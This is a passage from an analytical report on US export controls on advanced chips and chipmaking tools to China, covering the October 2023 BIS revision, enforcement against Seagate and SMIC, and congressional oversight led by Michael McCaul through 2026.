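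Eight days later Gallagher and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, made that criticism in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They called the October 2022 rules a "landmark" but said workarounds still gave China legal access to chips that could train AI models efficiently. They asked her to lower the 600-gigabyte connection threshold and to consider stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced computing power through the cloud (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Administration must strengthen export controls to maintain “technological edge” over Chinese military* (2023)).

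McCaul next worried that the administration might bargain the controls away. Bloomberg had reported that Raimondo might agree to a working group with the Chinese government on chip controls when she visited China in late August. On 18 August McCaul, Gallagher, Young Kim and Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to her that export controls "should not be up for negotiation, period" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul & Lawmakers Urge Commerce Secretary Raimondo to Abandon Chinese Working Group* (2023)). They argued that China had long presented such groups as concessions without changing the policies that had led to the controls.

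During the visit, Raimondo agreed to exchange information on how the United States enforces its controls, but said she was not negotiating over national security. Huawei launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip while she was there, which added to the pressure on BIS. BIS tightened the rules less than two months later, so the talks do not appear to have softened them.

### How far the October 2023 revision went

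BIS removed the connection-speed test, which went further than Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi had asked and meant that Nvidia could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the connection. If BIS had only lowered the threshold from 600 to, say, 300 gigabytes per second, Nvidia could have slowed the connection again.

It also closed a gap that their letter had not mentioned. Exporters now needed a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, so a Chinese company could no longer buy them freely through a foreign subsidiary. BIS also required licences for exports to other countries through which chips might reach China, although it would normally approve sales to customers there that had no such parent.

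BIS only asked for public comments on cloud computing, so a Chinese company that could not import an A100 might still rent time on one in a foreign data centre. BIS also did not impose the complete technology ban on Huawei that Gallagher wanted.

The chip industry got clearer calculations, an exemption for some consumer chips and 30 days' notice of most changes. But the revised rules covered more chips and more countries, so BIS addressed the industry's complaint about ambiguity more than its complaint about breadth.

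In late 2022 Estevez had expected no significant revisions. He was right that the aims would stay the same. *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, found no major departure from the original intention. The processing threshold stayed at 4,800. When Paul Scharre of CNAS had asked whether the limit would rise as chips improved, Estevez had called it a "floor" and said he expected to keep it.

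But the revision mattered to anyone buying or selling AI chips, because it ended unlicensed sales of the A800, which Nvidia had designed specifically for China. Estevez had predicted at CNAS that Chinese buyers would "of course" try to get round the rules and that BIS would look for ways to stop them. He seems to have underestimated how much BIS would have to change to do so, even though the A800 was probably already public when he spoke.

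The revision came seven months later than BIS had planned. BIS wrote that it had not given companies six months' notice of the 2022 rules because Chinese buyers would have used the time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. By the same reasoning, the delay in closing the A800 gap weakened the controls, since Chinese companies had about a year to stock up on a chip that BIS then decided they should not have.

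## Enforcement and the committee's follow-up, from 2023 to 2026

McCaul thought BIS did too little to punish companies that broke its rules on exports to China. BIS gave its fullest answer on 12 December 2023, when Matthew Axelrod, who ran enforcement under Estevez, testified to one of the committee's subcommittees (*Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, 2023).

### BIS's enforcement record

BIS sends officers abroad to make end-use checks, visits to confirm that American goods are where the exporter said they would be. In fiscal year 2023 they made more than 1,500 checks in over 60 countries, the most ever. China's government had previously not allowed a check for over two years. In October 2022 BIS began giving foreign governments 60 days to arrange one. If they missed the deadline, BIS could put the unchecked company on a warning list and, after another 60 days, on the Entity List. The threat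 seems to have worked, because officers completed more than 130 checks in China over the next year. But the US government had approved roughly 3,700 applications to export to China in 2022 alone, and BIS could check only a small fraction of the buyers.

In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million, the bureau's largest standalone penalty ever. Seagate, an American company, was one of only three big makers of hard disk drives. After BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020, the other two publicly announced that they had stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate kept selling, became Huawei's only supplier and shipped it millions of drives. Axelrod said that, to settle the case, Seagate admitted what it had done and accepted a suspended five-year export ban, which BIS can activate if the company breaks key terms.

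The fine is good evidence that BIS would punish a large American company for selling to Huawei, but weaker evidence that it could stop a violation in time. Seagate shipped millions of drives even though the other two suppliers had publicly stopped selling to Huawei, which gave BIS an obvious reason to look at Seagate.

The other main China case Axelrod cited involved Jonathan Soong, who worked for a NASA contractor. Soong received 20 months in prison for helping to send aeronautics software to Beihang University, which BIS had listed for its work on military rockets and drones. Most of Axelrod's remaining examples concerned Russia, Iran or gun trafficking. BIS also issued a record number of emergency orders suspending export privileges, but 26 were against Russian or Belarusian airlines and only nine involved other Russian or Chinese parties. Axelrod's examples were not a full list, but none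 was a case against Huawei or SMIC.

### The Huawei phone and the letter of September 2023

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Six months earlier Estevez had told the committee that SMIC could not make chips below 14 nanometres.

McCaul and nine other Republicans, including the chairs of the Armed Services, Energy and Commerce, and China committees, wrote to Estevez on 14 September. They said they were "extremely troubled and perplexed" by what they called BIS's inability to write and enforce effective rules. In the letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), they asked BIS to revoke every licence for Huawei and SMIC and deny all new ones, even for low-technology goods. They also asked it to put every subsidiary of the two companies on the Entity List and apply the foreign direct product rule to them.

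They also demanded sanctions freezing the companies' assets, a ban on importing SMIC chips, and criminal charges against executives of both companies. Estevez could not have met these demands himself, because the sanctions and the import ban depend on presidential powers and only the Justice Department can prosecute. The signatories asked for a briefing by 28 September.

They reasoned that American technology is so common in chipmaking that SMIC had probably broken US rules to make the processor. SMIC might have obtained restricted machines after BIS cut it off, or it might have bought the machines lawfully and then used them to make chips for Huawei, which could still require a licence under the foreign direct product rule. The phone alone was not enough to show which had happened, or whether SMIC had broken the law at all.

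In December 2023 Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of licensing at BIS, told the subcommittee that the controls were having an impact. As evidence, she noted that SMIC had removed 14-nanometre production from the services listed on its website (Kendler, 2023, *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). But Huawei had by then been selling phones with a more advanced SMIC chip for over three months, which undermined this claim of success.

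### The 90-day review

McCaul began his 90-day review of BIS in January 2023 and published the results on 7 December. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), he concluded that BIS had enabled a "virtually unrestricted flow" of American technology to companies controlled by the Communist Party and too often put business ahead of security. Much of his evidence was familiar, including the $23 billion in approvals from early 2022.

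Mayer Brown's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Releases Report on 90-Day Review of BIS* (2024) quotes McCaul as putting licensed exports of controlled goods to China at $1.5 billion in 2021, about 1% of all US exports there. He argued that the United States could therefore refuse all these sales without much effect on trade. But in the same year the government approved $222 billion of applications involving listed Chinese parties. The totals are not directly comparable, because the larger one also covers EAR99 goods and some products made abroad, but the gap is wide enough to support BIS's argument that the value of its approvals is a poor guide to what companies shipped.

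McCaul also argued that EAR99 goods could be sensitive, since BIS denied that category most often to listed Chinese companies in early 2022. This is thin evidence, because 15 of the 19 denials included controlled technology. EAR99 probably ranked first only because the controlled technology was split among several categories.

McCaul had a stronger argument when he pointed out that BIS can decide by itself that an export needs no licence, in which case the other departments may never see it. Estevez had defended the system by saying that four departments reviewed licences together, but that review covers only the exports for which companies apply for a licence. McCaul also said that BIS routinely ignored the other departments' advice on which goods to control, but he relied on unnamed officials for this claim.

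McCaul also wanted the Operating Committee to settle disputes by majority vote, instead of leaving the decision to its chair, who comes from BIS. According to *Key Republican slams lax enforcement of China tech trade curbs*, an article in the transport trade journal AJOT, he argued that the other departments seldom appealed because they had only five days to do so. If he was right, the low escalation rate that Estevez had cited in February 2023 is weaker evidence that the departments agreed.

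The proposal had precedent in federal law (50 U.S.C. § 4822), which already allowed majority votes on jet-engine technology, commercial communications satellites, and emerging or foundational technology. Its direct effect would have been small because few applications reached the Operating Committee. It might have mattered more indirectly, by making BIS more willing to compromise before a dispute got that far.

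McCaul's most sweeping proposal was that BIS should deny China all goods controlled for national security reasons, on the assumption that anything militarily useful would reach its army. BIS had used similar reasoning to restrict AI chips for every Chinese buyer. But Kendler defended a "scalpel approach", in which BIS would restrict key technologies without interfering unduly in harmless trade. She also repeated BIS's point that exporters don't submit applications they see as hopeless, and added that applications for China fell by 26.2% between 2021 and 2022. That could explain the fall, but so could other causes.

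McCaul also proposed that BIS automatically restrict any company at least half owned by listed parties, as the Treasury does with its sanctions. His example was SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that avoided the restrictions because BIS had listed only one of its subsidiaries. He criticised BIS for listing the chipmaker YMTC only in 2022, after more than a year of pressure.

The administration replied that BIS needed more money. A few days before the report came out, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo complained that her $200 million budget for controls was "like the cost of a few fighter jets". McCaul, Gallagher and Elise Stefanik, another senior Republican, answered that the problem was "not a matter of money, but political will", and that BIS would have to reform before it got more. Yet McCaul's own review found BIS short of staff and other resources, and proposed charging exporters licence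 fees to pay for enforcement. More money would have paid for more investigators, but it would not have changed the Huawei licensing policy, which BIS could have tightened at little cost.

### The hearing of 21 March 2024

When Estevez next appeared before the full committee, McCaul asked him whether SMIC had broken US export rules by making the 7-nanometre chips. "Potentially, yes," Estevez replied. McCaul said he was no scientist but thought SMIC had, and he called the chips a "gateway" to artificial intelligence.

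Estevez would not say whether BIS was investigating SMIC, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says*, though AJOT had reported in December that BIS was investigating the phone's processor. Estevez stressed that SMIC had obtained its tools before BIS tightened the controls in October 2023. That could explain how SMIC made the chips without smuggling in tools, but it also suggests BIS acted too late to keep the tools out.

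Estevez expected the problem to fade. He described SMIC's method as a "low yield process", meaning that too few of the chips worked for an ordinary company to profit. He said the tools would "ossify over time" and production would get worse. But a Chinese company with government backing may not need to profit, so low yields might not stop it from making chips. By late 2026, Chinese companies could run many AI tasks on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to an analyst quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The article does not identify the factory that made the chips, but Huawei had evidently kept a supply.

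McCaul and Estevez also agreed about how to restrict American investment in Chinese technology. Congress was debating whether to cover whole sectors or only named companies. Estevez said the sector approach was "way more effective" because named companies could change their names, leaving the government to play "whack-a-mole". He compared this with chip controls, where he could not tell whether a Chinese buyer would put a chip to military use. He said it was better to draw a "technological cut line" and keep everything above it out of China, and companies could then plan their business around the line, according to WTTL's *Eztevez asks Hill for funds to meet workload*.

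McCaul favoured the sector approach too, but Andy Barr wanted to sanction individual companies so that American investors would know exactly what the law allowed. Barr and a few other Republicans had argued for company sanctions at a committee hearing that January (SIFMA's *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might* (2024)). Estevez thought Congress could probably combine the two methods, and he agreed to study the question and report back.

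His argument helps explain why he trusted the AI-chip rules more than the Entity List. It did not resolve the dispute over Huawei, because McCaul objected to sales of goods that fell below any such threshold.

Estevez also asked for $223 million for the coming year, up from $191 million. He said that BIS employed only 150 enforcement agents and that the budget for its core work had not grown since 2010, after adjusting for inflation. Its computer systems used 1990s technology, so staff had to manually collect the data that Congress requested. This may explain some of the delays that McCaul had complained about since 2022. Estevez said that BIS had nevertheless achieved record numbers of criminal convictions, penalty cases and end-use checks in fiscal 2023. Those totals covered every country and do not measure how much technology still reached China.

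### Huawei's licences and SMIC's factories in 2024

The signatories of the September 2023 letter wanted BIS to revoke all of Huawei's licences, but it revoked only eight in the first half of 2024. Many of the 113 licences it had approved in 2020–21 were probably still valid. So few revocations suggest that BIS was reconsidering particular sales and had not abandoned the policy it inherited.

In November 2024 McCaul wrote to Estevez again, this time mainly about SMIC. The letter appears in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls*. He complained that BIS applied a presumption of denial to export licences only for SMIC South, the company's most advanced production line, and placed few or no restrictions on the rest. A "wafer bridge", built to move the silicon discs used to make chips, connected SMIC South to one of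 the less restricted plants. BIS might therefore refuse to license a machine for SMIC South but allow the same machine in the connected plant.

This was one of McCaul's best arguments. If wafers can cross the bridge, SMIC could use a machine in the neighbouring plant to help make advanced chips without moving the machine. A licence condition that only required the machine to stay where it was would not prevent that.

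McCaul was less careful when he called SMIC South's progress a "smoking gun" that proved a violation. In the same letter he suggested that BIS had probably approved enough licences for SMIC to stockpile what it needed. If so, some of the progress may have come from lawful purchases, and BIS's policy would be more at fault than SMIC's conduct. He also cited industry experts who thought SMIC might soon make more than a million of Huawei's AI chips, whereas Estevez had predicted in March that production would fade.

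McCaul called for immediate end-use checks at every SMIC plant in China. If the Chinese government refused a full audit, he wanted BIS to suspend all of SMIC's licences until BIS could certify to Congress that nobody was diverting the goods. BIS's usual threat of putting a company it could not check on the Entity List was of little use, because SMIC was already on it. Suspending the licences would have given BIS more leverage, but would also have stopped American companies' lawful sales to SMIC's older plants.

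### After Estevez

Estevez left BIS when the Biden administration ended in January 2025. Soon afterwards, officials told licensing staff to stop processing applications, a pause that lasted months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies, 66% of respondents had licence applications pending for at least three months. Such delays can block sales as effectively as denials, but they also affect harmless goods.

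BIS became more permissive about AI chips than it had been under Estevez. In November 2026 Brian Mast, who had succeeded McCaul as chairman, released data on licence applications from Nvidia and AMD. The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Barr had asked Estevez in 2023 how many licences went to companies on that list, and Mast's release included some of that information for a later period.

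BIS tightened its controls on cloud computing, however. On 16 November 2026, three years after asking for comments on the subject, it issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Data centres abroad must identify their users if they serve companies from China and certain other countries, and exporters face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). John Moolenaar, who by then chaired the House's China committee, said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

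The House had already passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, sponsored by Mike Lawler, who had questioned Estevez in 2023. When BIS issued its rule, senators were still seeking tougher legislation, including proposals to let Congress review licences for AI chips going to China and to make the Commerce Department track where chips went.

The Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, began under Estevez in 2024 and was also still open. The department did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. BIS under Estevez had therefore not ignored the suspected smuggling, but the investigation moved slowly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in December 2026 that he did not deny that chip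 smuggling had occurred, according to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

By then, McCaul was directing his old complaint at a Republican president. Huang had resigned in November over his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and President Trump intervened to have him reinstated. McCaul called this "unprecedented" and attributed it to economic considerations, according to VoteWiser's *GOP House member criticizes Trump intervention for Huang's Nvidia reinstatement* (2026). He also described Nvidia's chip sales to China as "borderline treason" (KPRC AM 950, *McCaul Calls Chip Sales To China Borderline Treason*, 2026). Tao reported that McCaul expected both parties to support a bill on chip exports in the next Congress.
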